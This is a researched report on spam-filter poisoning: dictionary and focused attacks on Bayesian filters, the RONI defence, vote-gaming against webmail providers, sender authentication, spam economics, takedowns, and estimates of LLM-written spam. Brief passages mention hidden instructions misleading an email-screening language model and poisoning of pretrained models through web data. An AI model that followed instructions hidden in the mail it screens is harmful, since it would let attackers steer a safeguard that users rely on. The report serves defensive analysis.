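When the user corrected the mistake, POPFile added 1,000 to the spam count of the repeated word, which poisoned the filter. Guillion and Graham-Cumming sent three spam messages stuffed with "thanks", "next" and "end", and told POPFile they were spam. It then blocked a real email from an acquaintance who had written to say thanks, promise a reply next week and wish the recipient a nice week-end. They had chosen the words to match that email, but pointed out that a spammer sending hundreds of messages might choose them by chance. POPFile could easily fix the flaw by capping the number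 of times it counted a word in one message, or by ignoring words that were almost neutral.

Nelson and colleagues showed in 2008 that SpamBayes was vulnerable too, although it counts each word only once per message. They imagined an organisation that retrained the filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on everybody's mail. The attacker could choose an email's text but not its headers, and the organisation always labelled the attack emails as spam.

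Each email in the dictionary attack contained either all 98,568 words of an English dictionary or the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussions, which include slang and common misspellings. The training set had 10,000 messages, half of them spam. After the attacker added 101 emails containing the Usenet list, about 1% of the total, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

The SpamBayes formula helps explain why so few messages did so much damage. A word that appears in 5 of the 5,000 spam messages and 50 of the 5,000 legitimate ones has a score of 0.001 / 0.011, or about 0.09. After the attack it appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, so its share of spam rises to about 0.021 and its score to about 0.68. A word twenty times as common, appearing in 2% of spam and 20% of legitimate mail, also starts at 0.09 but rises to only about 0.16. The attack therefore distorts the scores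 of fairly rare words most, such as names and technical terms, which are the words that make a personal filter accurate.

The attack was larger than the figure of 1% suggests. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that at 2% of messages, the attack emails contained 6.4 to 7 times as many words as all the original mail combined. At 1%, the attack emails would still contain more than three times as many. Anyone who checked message sizes would have noticed them.

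In a focused attack, the attacker wants the filter to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid. This takes much less text, because the attacker includes only words likely to appear in that email. Nelson and colleagues tried this on 20 target emails, with an inbox of 5,000 messages and 300 attack emails. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target, the filter reclassified 60% of the targets from ham to "unsure" or "spam". With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, it misclassified the target 32% of the time.

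*Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), a book chapter on the same attacks, lists BogoFilter, the Thunderbird mail program and SpamAssassin as using the same learning algorithm as SpamBayes. SpamAssassin, however, combined the algorithm's word scores with other evidence, so corrupted scores would not necessarily determine what happened to a message.

### Testing a message before learning from it

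Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which measures how much harm a message would do before adding it to the training data. RONI trains a small filter on 20 messages picked at random from the existing mail and tests it on 50 others. It then retrains the filter with the new message included and repeats the test. It does this with five random samples and rejects the new message if including it raises the average number of mistakes too much.

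The researchers tried this on 120 ordinary spam messages and on 15 copies of each of seven kinds of dictionary attack. Every dictionary email reduced the number of correctly recognised legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off anywhere between those numbers caught every attack email without rejecting any ordinary spam.

RONI easily catches a dictionary email because it contains words from almost every legitimate message, including those in the test sample. A focused attack targets an email that hasn't arrived yet. Unless the test sample includes something similar, training on the attack message doesn't cause the filter to make more mistakes, and RONI accepts it. RONI could not tell focused attack emails from ordinary spam.

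The result for dictionary attacks was also preliminary. A single bad message has far more influence in a training set of 20 than in one of 10,000. This makes the damage easier to see, but ordinary spam also did noticeable damage in such a small test. Nelson and colleagues did not try spreading the dictionary over many smaller emails, each of which would presumably have done less harm.

The other defence moved the thresholds instead of correcting the corrupted scores. If an attack raises the scores of all mail, spam may still score higher than legitimate mail, so new thresholds can separate the two. This stopped SpamBayes from labelling any legitimate mail as spam, but it put almost all the spam into the "unsure" category, even when attack emails made up only 1% of the inbox. A user would have had to sort that spam by hand.

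### Why spammers left the dictionaries alone

Mason (2008) wrote in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, that the attack was very similar to the one he had published with Stern and Shepherd four years earlier. He said he hadn't seen spammers use such attacks since. He worked on SpamAssassin, so he was well placed to notice them. A focused attack would have been harder to see, since its only symptom might be one missing email that the recipient didn't know to expect.

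When people talked about "Bayes poison" at the time, they usually meant padding, which affected the filter's training only as a by-product. Anthony Baxter, a SpamBayes developer, said in a January 2004 article circulated by the Information Security News mailing list that at least half the spam he looked at contained a paragraph or two of random text. In *Random Word Spam*, a reply to an administrator worried about such messages, Skoll (2004) said that he did not see them ruin databases in practice. He said that a well-designed filter regularly deleted rare words, and that the padding was so odd that his own filter recognised it when it appeared again.

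Stern and colleagues had explained in advance why spammers might not bother with deliberate poisoning. It would require all the biggest senders to pad their messages with common words, which would make those messages more likely to be caught. A spammer who skipped the padding would reach more inboxes than the competition and still benefit if users abandoned their filters. Stern and colleagues compared this to the Prisoner's Dilemma from game theory, in which each player does better by not cooperating, although all would gain if everyone cooperated.

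The attack would also have been slow. A filter already trained on years of clean mail would hardly change after a few new messages, and Stern and colleagues did not consider the attack an immediate danger. Dictionary emails would have worked faster, but 90,000 words take up about half a megabyte, and a bulk spammer earned about a hundredth of a cent per message. Someone with a grudge against one company could have afforded to send a hundred of these emails, but a spammer could not have afforded to send enough to corrupt millions of personal filters.

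Graham-Cumming concluded in 2006 that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". The available evidence supports him on attacks that relied on honest labels.

### Voting for spam

Nelson and colleagues noted, but did not test, that an attacker who could get messages labelled as ham would be able to do more, including putting spam into the inbox. This would be difficult on a personal filter, because the victim decides what counts as ham. But a large webmail service learns from the clicks of all its users, and an attacker can open an account.

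In June 2010, Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen, a spammer it had already sued in 2003, over what it believed was one of the largest spam attacks ever on Hotmail. Scarrow (2010), writing for Microsoft in *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*, said the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate. According to the complaint, as reported in Online Media Daily's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters*, they moved up to 200,000 of their own messages a day from junk folders to inboxes. An associate then allegedly contacted Microsoft, cited the resulting statistics as proof that people wanted the mail, and persuaded the company to unblock it.

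These were Microsoft's allegations in a lawsuit, but the company had little reason to invent the embarrassing detail that its own staff had believed the figures. Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010) concluded that developers should expect spammers to abuse any filter that learns from user feedback.

Spammers could also vote from other people's accounts. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found that spammers were using bots to control compromised accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam. This "vote gaming attack" made the provider slower to act against the computers sending the spam. By looking for clusters of accounts, the researchers identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

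In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups also regularly tried to throw off Gmail's filter by reporting massive amounts of spam as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He did not say how much extra spam reached inboxes, so his account is evidence that spammers thought the attack worth trying, but much weaker evidence that it worked.

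Vote gaming avoids most of the difficulties that made dictionary attacks unattractive. The spammer doesn't have to spoil the advertisement with padding or wait for users to abandon their filters, and the benefit goes mainly to the spammer who arranges the votes. Spammers therefore did use poisoning against shared filters, at Hotmail, at Gmail and at the provider that Ramachandran and colleagues studied, but the word-based version that gave "Bayesian poisoning" its name was mostly a research finding.

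### Limiting what one voter can do

Bursztein recommended three precautions. A provider should limit how much of the training data can come from any small group of users or internet addresses, for example by giving less weight to each additional report from the same user. Before switching to a newly trained filter, it should run the old and new versions on the same mail and investigate any large differences in the results. It should also keep a hand-picked set of attacks and normal messages that every new filter must classify correctly.

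The last two precautions resemble RONI, except that they test a whole filter instead of a single message. They have the same weakness, because they would reveal a filter that had become generally worse but could easily miss a change that affected only one supplier's invoices. Bursztein also warned against letting reports penalise a sender automatically, because attackers use complaints to get legitimate content blocked. In his example, a group of users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in app stores.

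A provider can also choose which messages people label. Hotmail asked more than 100,000 volunteers a day to classify a message sent to them, according to Heckerman and co-authors. An attacker trying to control 1% of those labels would have needed over 1,000 false answers every day from accounts that Hotmail had selected. Users could move mail out of a junk folder without being invited, which is how the Mizhen scheme could allegedly produce 200,000 votes a day.

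Gmail combined several systems, including a sender-reputation score and two different kinds of classifier, so corrupting one of them would not necessarily get a message delivered. Google has since added a language model. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* reported in December 2024 that this model blocked 20% more spam than before and reviewed 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day. That should help Google check complaints in bulk, provided that instructions hidden in an email don't mislead the model. Google did not say whether the model also checked "not spam" votes.

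Those votes still have commercial value. According to Google Cloud documentation, a sender's messages are more likely to reach Gmail inboxes if a user clicks "Not Spam". On its sales page *Warm Up Your Gmail Account and Reach the Inbox*, which was online in 2026, Mailwarm offers to produce this signal automatically. It promises five "positive interactions" for every message in its programme, including opening the email, moving it out of the spam folder and marking it as non-spam. WarmInbox, which simulates opens, clicks and replies, had a listing on Google's marketplace that was updated in November 2025.

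Google has tried to stop some of this. Growbots, another vendor, told customers it was switching off its warm-up feature for Gmail because Google regarded warm-up tools that connect through its API as a breach of its terms. The vendors' promises don't prove that simulated clicks fool Gmail, and their customers may be ordinary businesses. But their service is much like what Microsoft accused Mizhen of arranging for himself, and a phisher with a newly registered domain would have an obvious use for it.

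Academic work on poisoning has continued, often assuming a much more capable attacker. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) describes spam filters as a classical target because an adversary can partly control the data used to retrain them. In its experiments, which include a collection of 4,601 emails, the attacker can add poisoned examples equal to between 5% and 20% of the number of real ones. At a service that collected 100,000 labels a day, 5% would mean 5,000 poisoned examples daily.

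A filter built on a large pretrained model may also be vulnerable through the model's training data, which often includes text and images collected from the web. *SAGE* cites work by Carlini and colleagues, who showed that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of certain web-scale image collections by buying expired domains that the collections still linked to. That is a much smaller share than in the spam experiments, and nobody in these studies used this method to get an email past a filter.

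Poisoning a filter is a poor choice for a criminal sending a single fraudulent invoice. One message, or even fifty, will hardly change a filter that learns from millions of people. A focused attack could in principle make the filter hide the real supplier's emails, and an intruder who had read earlier invoices could guess well over 30% of the words in the next one. But the attack would require sending the victim a hundred or more spam messages first, and an intruder with access to the mailbox could simply delete the real invoice.

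Mass phishing is closer to the old spam business, and a large campaign could benefit from false votes. A language model can write any number of different messages, but it would not help much with the difficult part, which is getting thousands of accounts that the provider trusts enough to count their votes.

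## What reduced spam besides better text filters?

*The War Against Spam*, a short account by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen of Google's defences from about 2007, calls fighting spam "a success story of real-world machine learning". It lists five kinds of defence, only some of which analysed the message's content: hand-written rules, rules inferred by a learning system, clustering, a score for each sender's past behaviour, and checks on whether the sender's address was genuine. The paper does not report how much spam each of them stopped, so evidence about their separate effects has to come from elsewhere.

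### Less spam delivered, or less spam sent?

In March 2009, more than six years after Graham published his filter, spam made up 94% of all email, according to Newser's *After Respite, Spam Now 94% of All Email* (2009), which took the figure from Google's email-security division, Postini. This counts all mail, including the spam that filters went on to block, so even a perfect filter would have left it at 94%. The share is simply

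share = spam / (spam + legitimate mail)

A fall in spam's share of email doesn't show whether spammers sent less or legitimate mail, such as newsletters and receipts, grew. When the share is 94%, there are 94 spam messages for every 6 legitimate ones. If spammers sent half as many, the share would fall to 47 in 53, or 89%. If spam held steady and legitimate mail doubled, it would fall to 94 in 106, which is also 89%.

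A year later the share was holding steady, according to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010). Industry estimates for the early 2020s put it at roughly half of all email, a drop from about sixteen spam messages per legitimate one to about one. But these estimates come from companies with different customers and counting methods, and several defences were spreading during the same years, so the long-run share is weak evidence of which defences worked.

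Spammers hadn't given up. In October 2023, Gmail was still blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day (Kumaran, 2023, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*).

### Judging the sender instead of the message

A blocklist is a list of internet addresses that have sent spam. A mail server can check whether the computer delivering a message has an address on the list and, if so, refuse the message without reading it. One blocklist, the Composite Blocking List, contained 4 to 6 million addresses in 2008. Its operators found them with spamtraps, which are email addresses set up to attract spam.

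The best evidence on how well blocklisting worked comes from *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008). The researchers had infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of infected computers that send spam on command). Of 40,864 infected computers that reported back on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the blocklist at some point. Most of these were listed before the researchers saw them receive instructions to send spam, typically by more than four days. Half of the other listed computers appeared within an hour and a half of receiving instructions. Storm varied the text of its messages to get past filters, but this didn't help it avoid the blocklist, which identified computers by their addresses.

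Most mail providers accepted less spam from a computer after it appeared on the blocklist. Kanich and colleagues pointed out that text filters might have learned to recognise the campaign in the meantime, so the blocklist may not explain the whole drop. They also found many small domains that seemed to have no effective defence.

The researchers' test accounts at Hotmail and Gmail allow a more direct comparison. Hotmail refused most of the Storm spam when the infected computers tried to deliver it. Gmail accepted much more and then moved it to the junk folder. None of the pharmacy advertisements reached the inbox at Hotmail, and about 1 in 15,000 did at Gmail. At least for one campaign, a provider could apparently get nearly the same result by refusing spam at delivery or by sorting it afterwards.

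Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, studied a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. In October and early November 2008, the provider stopped between 32% and 56% of its incoming spam before it reached the content filter. It used blocklists, refused mail to customers who seemed to be under attack, and strictly enforced the technical rules for email on sending computers. It also used greylisting, which temporarily rejects mail from an unfamiliar sender on the assumption that a real mail server will try again. The content filter had to handle the rest, so neither approach would have been enough alone at this provider.

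Sender reputation is a more flexible version of the same idea. Gmail kept statistics on how much spam and how much wanted mail came from each source, such as an internet address or a domain (the part of an email address after the @ sign). A simplified score would be

reputation = wanted messages / (wanted messages + spam messages)

Gmail calculated a mail source's reputation as the percentage of its messages that were wanted, so a server that had sent 200 wanted messages and 9,800 spam messages had a reputation of 2%. Gmail immediately labelled mail from very low-scoring sources as spam, regardless of content. The counts came from Gmail's own classifiers and from user votes, which spammers tried to fake.

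Spammers responded to these defenses by changing where they sent mail from. Blocklists pushed them from their own servers to botnets, which gave them many IP addresses with no record of spamming. As reputation and authentication spread, Taylor and colleagues saw spammers open thousands of accounts at reputable webmail services and send from there. The spammers had people, sometimes for pay, solve the puzzles meant to block automated sign-ups.

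Some spammers also tried to benefit from the good reputation of other domains by naming them in their messages. Bursztein describes one who noticed that Gmail displayed only the last of several repeated attachments, and who filled an earlier, invisible one with the names of reputable domains. This is a good-word attack that uses domains instead of words.

### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC check

An email has two sender addresses. The recipient sees the one in the From line. The other, the envelope address, tells mail servers where to return a message they can't deliver. Email originally had no way of checking either, so a phisher could simply write a bank's real address in the From line. Three standards now let the receiving server check for this:

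1. **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) checks the server. The owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server looks up the domain in the envelope address and checks whether the server that has contacted it is on the list.
2. **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) checks a signature. The sender's system signs the message with a secret key and names the domain that is vouching for it. The receiving server gets the matching public key from that domain's records and confirms that nobody has altered the signed parts.
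3. **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) checks the From line. The receiving server compares the domain that the recipient sees with the domains that passed SPF and DKIM. The domain's owner also publishes a policy on what should happen to mail that fails: nothing, the junk folder or rejection.

A message passes DMARC if

(SPF passes and its domain matches the From line) or (DKIM passes and its domain matches the From line)

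A phisher can pass SPF and DKIM with their own domain while the From line names a bank. That message fails DMARC because neither domain that passed matches the one in the From line.

A phisher can easily get around this. They can register a lookalike domain, with an extra hyphen or a swapped letter, and set up all three standards for it correctly. They can also use a free webmail account with the chief executive's name as the display name. If they have hijacked a supplier's mailbox, the message comes from the supplier's real server with a valid signature, so it passes every check. The standards establish which domain sent a message, but not whether that domain belongs to the company the reader has in mind or whether the account's owner wrote the message.

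SPF and DKIM checks also fail for some legitimate mail. A server that forwards a message usually isn't on the original domain's SPF list, and a mailing list that adds a footer breaks the DKIM signature. A domain owner who asks for every failing message to be rejected therefore risks losing legitimate mail.

### Rules for bulk senders

Authentication standards are of little use unless legitimate senders adopt them, because a provider can't reject unauthenticated mail when much of it is genuine. In 2022, Google began requiring some form of authentication for mail to Gmail. Kumaran reported that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users fell by 75%.

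Google and Yahoo announced stricter rules for bulk senders in October 2023, and Google's took effect in February 2024. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, a bulk sender is a domain that sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts in 24 hours. A domain that does this once counts as a bulk sender permanently. It must:

- use both SPF and DKIM, and make sure that at least one of them matches the From line
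- publish a DMARC policy
- let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click
- keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%.

For a sender of 5,000 messages, 0.3% is only 15 complaints. The DMARC requirement is weaker than it sounds, because a sender can set its policy to "none", asking the receiving server to take no action when a message fails.

Google enforced the rules gradually. It began with temporary errors on a small portion of the offending mail and planned to start rejecting some of it in April 2024, according to TechRadar's *Gmail is getting tough on spam*. In November 2025 it stepped up enforcement, with temporary and permanent rejections. In May 2025 Microsoft introduced similar authentication requirements for high-volume mail to its consumer Outlook addresses.

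The measured effects are large, but they mostly concern authentication. Valimail, which sells email authentication services, reported Google's figures for 2024 in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, and senders sent 265 billion fewer of them. A phisher who sets up SPF and DKIM for a lookalike domain also reduces the number of unauthenticated messages.

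Scam reports are a more direct measure of harm, and Gmail users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. Google credited the security features it had launched over the past year, but did not separate out the effect of its rules for senders. The figure also leaves out scams that users believed.

The bulk-sender rules do little to prevent business email compromise. They don't cover mail sent to accounts on Google Workspace, Google's service for businesses, and someone who sends twenty fake invoices doesn't count as a bulk sender.

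### One sale in twelve million messages

Filters and sender checks reduce how much spam arrives. Whether spammers keep sending it depends on whether it still pays:

profit per message = conversion rate × income per sale − cost of sending

Before 2008 there were only anecdotes about spam's conversion rate, the share of messages that lead to a sale. Kanich and colleagues measured it by running eight of the relay machines that passed instructions to the Storm botnet's infected computers. They changed the links in the outgoing spam to lead to a harmless copy of the advertised site. Storm would have sent the messages anyway, so the experiment created no extra spam.

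One campaign advertised an online pharmacy. Another told people they had received an electronic postcard and asked them to download a program. In the original campaign, that program would have infected their computers.

| | Pharmacy | Fake postcard |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 21,100,000 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 |
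| Purchases attempted, or programs run | 28 | 316 |

The copy of the pharmacy's shop couldn't take money, so a "sale" here means that a visitor reached the purchase page. There was one sale for every 12.4 million messages, a conversion rate of about 0.000008%. That is less than a hundredth of the 0.001% in Carpinter and Hunt's example. The 28 sales would have brought in $2,731.88.

The fake postcard succeeded once in about 265,000 messages, 47 times as often as the advertisement. Recipients had to download a file instead of entering a credit card number, and they didn't have to want a product. Phishing shares these advantages, but the rates come from one botnet, and Kanich and colleagues strongly cautioned against using them in other contexts.

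The pharmacy spam would lose money if the spammer paid somebody else to send it. Delivery reportedly cost a little under $80 per million messages. The average purchase was nearly $100, so a spammer earning a 50% commission would need a sale every 625,000 messages to break even. Storm's sales rate was about a twentieth of that. Since the campaign carried on, the researchers suspected that Storm's operators were sending the spam for themselves, at little cost beyond a few programmers' wages. They estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of the botnet's activity, so the whole campaign might have produced $3.5 million a year in sales.

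Better filters didn't make spammers stop, partly because sending more messages cost them almost nothing. If a filter halves the number of messages that get through, a spammer who owns a botnet can send twice as many. Kanich and colleagues thought content filters had forced spammers both to vary their messages and to send more of them.

But small margins also leave a business vulnerable to any cost it can't offset by sending more messages. Most spammers worked as affiliates of a programme that ran the online shop, took the payments and paid them a commission. In slides on the economics of these programmes, Savage (2013) put the programmes' profit at 16.3% of revenue and showed that 10% of affiliates brought in about 80% of the money. Making a few of these participants lose money might therefore reduce spam more than blocking another billion messages.

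### Cutting off the servers

A chokepoint is a service that many attackers depend on and few organisations control. McColo, a hosting company in California, was one in 2008. It housed the servers that controlled several large botnets, which sent more than 75% of the world's spam, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). Complaints to McColo had achieved nothing, but on 11 November its two internet suppliers disconnected it after seeing the results of a *Washington Post* investigation.

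Spam fell by 70% after the shutdown, according to Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009). The shutdown almost certainly caused the drop, because the infected computers lost contact with their controllers and the volume fell immediately. Spam began to rise again after two weeks. By January it was up 156% from its low point, which would put it at about 77% of the old level, and by the second half of March, about four months after the shutdown, it had returned to that level (Google, 2009).

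It probably reduced spam in inboxes less than it reduced spam traffic. At the British provider, the number of messages stopped by blocklists fell by a larger proportion than spam as a whole. Rejected mail to non-existent addresses, which had reached 900,000 messages on some days, fell to about 50,000. Simple checks were therefore already catching much of the spam that disappeared. Clayton noted that users who relied only on blocklists would have seen less improvement than the headlines suggested.

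*Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* found that 87% of the regions that sent spam were sending less of it, even though total volume had recovered. Google suspected that spammers were building sturdier botnets and running them below full capacity to avoid exposing another host.

Later shutdowns achieved less. Spam recovered in under a month after the hosting company 3FN went offline in 2009, and in two days after Real Host was shut down. Defenders then targeted the botnets themselves, including Mega-D, which had infected more than 250,000 computers. Spam fell by 12% between the last quarter of 2009 and the first quarter of 2010, but was still 6% higher than a year before. Google concluded that spammers who lost a botnet bought, rented or built another.

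There is less evidence that anti-spam law reduced spam. Government agencies helped with the botnet takedowns of early 2010, which had no dramatic effect on spam volume. Police and regulators closed some affiliate programmes when they had jurisdiction, but none of these studies measured a lasting fall in spam from a prosecution or a statute.

### Cutting off the money

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for a part of the business that spammers couldn't replace so quickly. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, traced the companies behind the advertised shops, and placed more than 100 orders for medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. The bank statements for these orders showed which banks had accepted the money.

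| What a shop needed | How concentrated it was | Cost of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | One registrar handled almost 40% of the advertised domains | Under $1 in bulk |
| Web hosting | One company hosted just over 10% of the web servers | As little as $30 a month |
| A bank to accept card payments | Three banks served over 95% of the advertised goods | Days or weeks of checks, plus set-up fees |

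Banks were harder for sellers to replace than registrars or hosts. A few registrars and hosts also served much of the trade, which made them seem like promising targets, but a seller who lost a domain could have another within minutes. Few banks would knowingly take such a customer. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that Western banks could refuse to settle these payments, and could update their list of suspect banks faster than sellers could open new accounts.

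According to Krebs on Security (2012), the researchers gave their test results to a trade group, the International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition (IACC), and companies whose trademarks the sellers had infringed used the results to complain to Visa. Visa's contracts prohibited merchants from selling goods that were illegal in the buyer's country. In June 2011 Visa tightened its rules and increased its fines for banks that broke them.

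*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani et al., 2012) followed 40 affiliate programmes for two years by repeatedly buying from them. It compared what happened after programmes stopped using payment accounts that had drawn a complaint with what happened after they stopped using accounts that hadn't.

| Next purchase from the same programme | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
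| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Never succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints usually forced a programme to change banks, which was expensive. Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months, and a seller who lost the account could also lose that money, sometimes more than $1 million. But a complaint only slightly raised the chance that sales would stop. Trademark owners also chose which accounts to pursue, so the programmes that drew complaints and those that didn't weren't random samples.

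Complaints hurt sellers of pirated software most. One large manufacturer complained about every seller and then about each new account they opened. Purchases stopped after complaints about 6 of the 16 software accounts reported, compared with 4 of the 32 pharmacy accounts. "All OEM affiliate programs have closed", wrote a participant in a Russian-language forum, where "OEM" is the trade's name for pirated software. The pharmacies had more money and more sophisticated operations, and they faced a less thorough opponent.

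Sellers also adapted by trying to avoid orders from investigators. Fourteen pharmacy programmes telephoned customers to confirm their orders. By 2016, payment processors were sharing lists of suspected test buyers, according to McCoy (2016). The pressure still continued, and the IACC credits its programme with closing more than 5,000 merchant accounts connected to over 200,000 websites.

McCoy and colleagues measured whether shops could take money, not how many emails were sent. A shop without a bank probably stops paying spammers, but the same programmes also advertised through search engines and malware. The study is strong evidence that the payment system was a weak point, but only indirect evidence that attacking it reduced spam. A phisher who wants a password doesn't need a merchant account, and one who diverts a company's payment needs a different kind of bank account.

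### Which defences depended on wording

| Defence | Did it depend on wording? | What the spammer had to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Text filter | Yes | The words |
| Sender reputation | Partly | The address or domain |
| Blocklist based on spamtraps | Hardly at all | The infected computer |
| SPF, DKIM and DMARC | No | The forged address |
| Server shutdown | No | The control servers |
| Payment complaint | No | The bank |

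Sender reputation isn't fully independent of text filtering, because Gmail calculated it partly from the results of text classifiers. If those classifiers accept a well-written phishing email and the recipient doesn't report it, the email improves the sender's reputation.

The other non-text defences would work just as well against flawlessly written phishing, because a language model can't remove an address from a blocklist or forge a DKIM signature. However, blocklists and reputation scores depend on the sender having already sent enough mail to leave a record. Storm's computers were easy to list because they sent mail to hundreds of millions of addresses, some of which were spamtraps. A criminal who sends one message from a supplier's hijacked mailbox has a genuine domain, a valid signature and the supplier's good reputation, so the recipient's filter can check little except the message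 itself.

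## How much malicious email do language models write, and what do attackers use them for?

Nobody can tell for certain from an email's text whether a person or a language model wrote it, but a person almost certainly wrote any email sent before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Wei Hao and colleagues at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email-security company Barracuda used that date to estimate how much malicious email language models write. Their study, which the ACM Internet Measurement Conference accepted in 2025, was the first academic work to quantify this, according to Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*. They concluded that by April 2025 language models were writing at least about 51% of the spam in their data and about 14% of the business email compromise (BEC) attacks.

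### Counting with a detector that makes mistakes

Hao and colleagues ran three methods for recognising LLM-written text on hundreds of thousands of emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* explains that they used the emails from before ChatGPT to estimate each method's false-alarm rate, since any of those emails attributed to a model was almost certainly misclassified. A method that never flagged anything would raise no false alarms, so they also tested the methods on a varied set of emails that they had generated with LLMs.

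Both checks are necessary because the share of emails that a detector flags is not the share that models wrote:

share flagged = p × t + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the true share of LLM-written emails, t is the share of those that the detector recognises, and f is the share of human-written emails that it flags by mistake. Solving for p gives

p = (share flagged − f) / (t − f)

Suppose a detector recognises 80% of LLM-written emails, wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones, and flags 30% of this month's spam. The true share of LLM-written spam is then (0.30 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 37%. Someone who didn't trust the 80% figure could assume that the detector misses nothing, which gives (0.30 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01), or about 29%. This is a minimum, because any missed emails would raise the share. Hao and colleagues also presented their estimates as lower bounds, basing them on the most precise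 of their three methods.

All three methods showed attackers using LLMs more after ChatGPT came out, which makes the trend more convincing than any single percentage. *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated* (Greenberg) reported that the AI-written share of spam rose continually from November 2022 to early 2024. The AI-written share of BEC rose much more slowly.

The lower bound holds only if f, the share of human-written emails flagged by mistake, has stayed the same. The researchers could measure f on mail from 2022 but not on mail from 2025, because by then they no longer knew which emails people had written. If people have picked up habits of chatbot prose since 2022, a detector will flag more of their emails by mistake. A few more percentage points of error would hardly affect an estimate of 51%, but could account for a good part of an estimate of 14%.

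The "LLM-written" category includes emails that a model wrote in full, and probably many that scammers wrote themselves before having a model correct the English.

### What a sample of detected mail leaves out

Barracuda could only supply emails that it had detected. If LLM-written attacks escape detection more often than other attacks, they are underrepresented in the data, and the estimate is too low for malicious mail as a whole.

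Suppose criminals send 1,000 BEC emails, of which a model wrote 200. The filter catches 90% of the human-written ones, which is 720, but only 60% of the LLM-written ones, which is 120. A researcher who studies the 840 caught emails will find that a model wrote 14% of them, although the true share is 20%. Half of the 160 emails that got through are LLM-written. A finding of 14% would be correct if the filter caught both kinds equally often, and too high if it caught LLM-written emails more often. Nobody knows the catch rates for real attacks, so the study's estimate could be too low, correct or too high.

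The mail also came from the customers of one company, a limitation that CybersecAsia pointed out. Most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken. The figures could be quite different for Japanese or Finnish companies, because criminals who write to them may gain more from a model that writes fluent Japanese or Finnish.

The two figures cover spam and BEC attacks, not phishing in general. A fake bank notice sent to a million people is not a BEC attack, and most security companies wouldn't class it as ordinary spam. Some news coverage blurred these categories. Greenberg wrote that AI was responsible for 51% of "all malicious and spam emails", but the figure applies only to spam.

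Security companies have published much higher numbers. *SoK* (2025), an academic review of phishing campaigns written by LLMs, cites a report by the security-training company KnowBe4 that 82% of phishing emails involve LLMs. This doesn't necessarily contradict 14%, since the two figures describe different kinds of attack and "involving" an LLM is a vague term. But Hao and colleagues' figures are the better guide, at least for the attacks they cover, because the researchers checked their detectors against mail from before ChatGPT, and KnowBe4 sells training against phishing.

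These estimates are also getting old. Barracuda (2026) noted that an article in *MIT Technology Review* was still using the April 2025 estimate for spam in February 2026. The true shares have probably risen since, because they were rising steadily before. Measuring them is also becoming harder. Sublime Security's *Using AI Signals Within Malicious Email for Attack Detection and Threat Hunting* quotes a warning that reliable detection may become impossible as models write more like people. If a detector misses more LLM-written emails each year, it could show a falling share while the true share grows.

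### Better English and more versions

Graham thought in 2003 that only AI could rewrite a sales pitch in innocent language. In Barracuda's data, spammers mostly used it for the more modest task of polishing their writing. The LLM-written emails were more formal than the human-written ones, with fewer grammatical errors and more sophisticated language, but they were no more urgent. Pressing the reader to act at once is an old trick in fraud, and attackers were apparently still using it, in better English. Hao told Wang that attackers were mainly improving the quality of their emails "rather than altering attack strategies".

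Among criminals, LLMs would most help those who don't write English well. People have learned over decades to distrust emails with bad spelling, and an LLM can correct the spelling at almost no cost.

The researchers also found emails that looked like reworded versions of one another. Barracuda compared this to A/B testing, in which marketers send two versions of an advertisement and keep the one that more people click on. The comparison may overstate what the spammers were doing, because an A/B test requires someone to record which version did better, and the emails contain no evidence of that. A spammer might also produce variants just to avoid sending identical messages, as the operators of the Storm botnet did years before LLMs existed. In TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, Hao said that attackers were primarily using AI to evade spam filters and to reduce errors. The reduction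 in errors is visible in the text, but the intention to evade filters is an inference.

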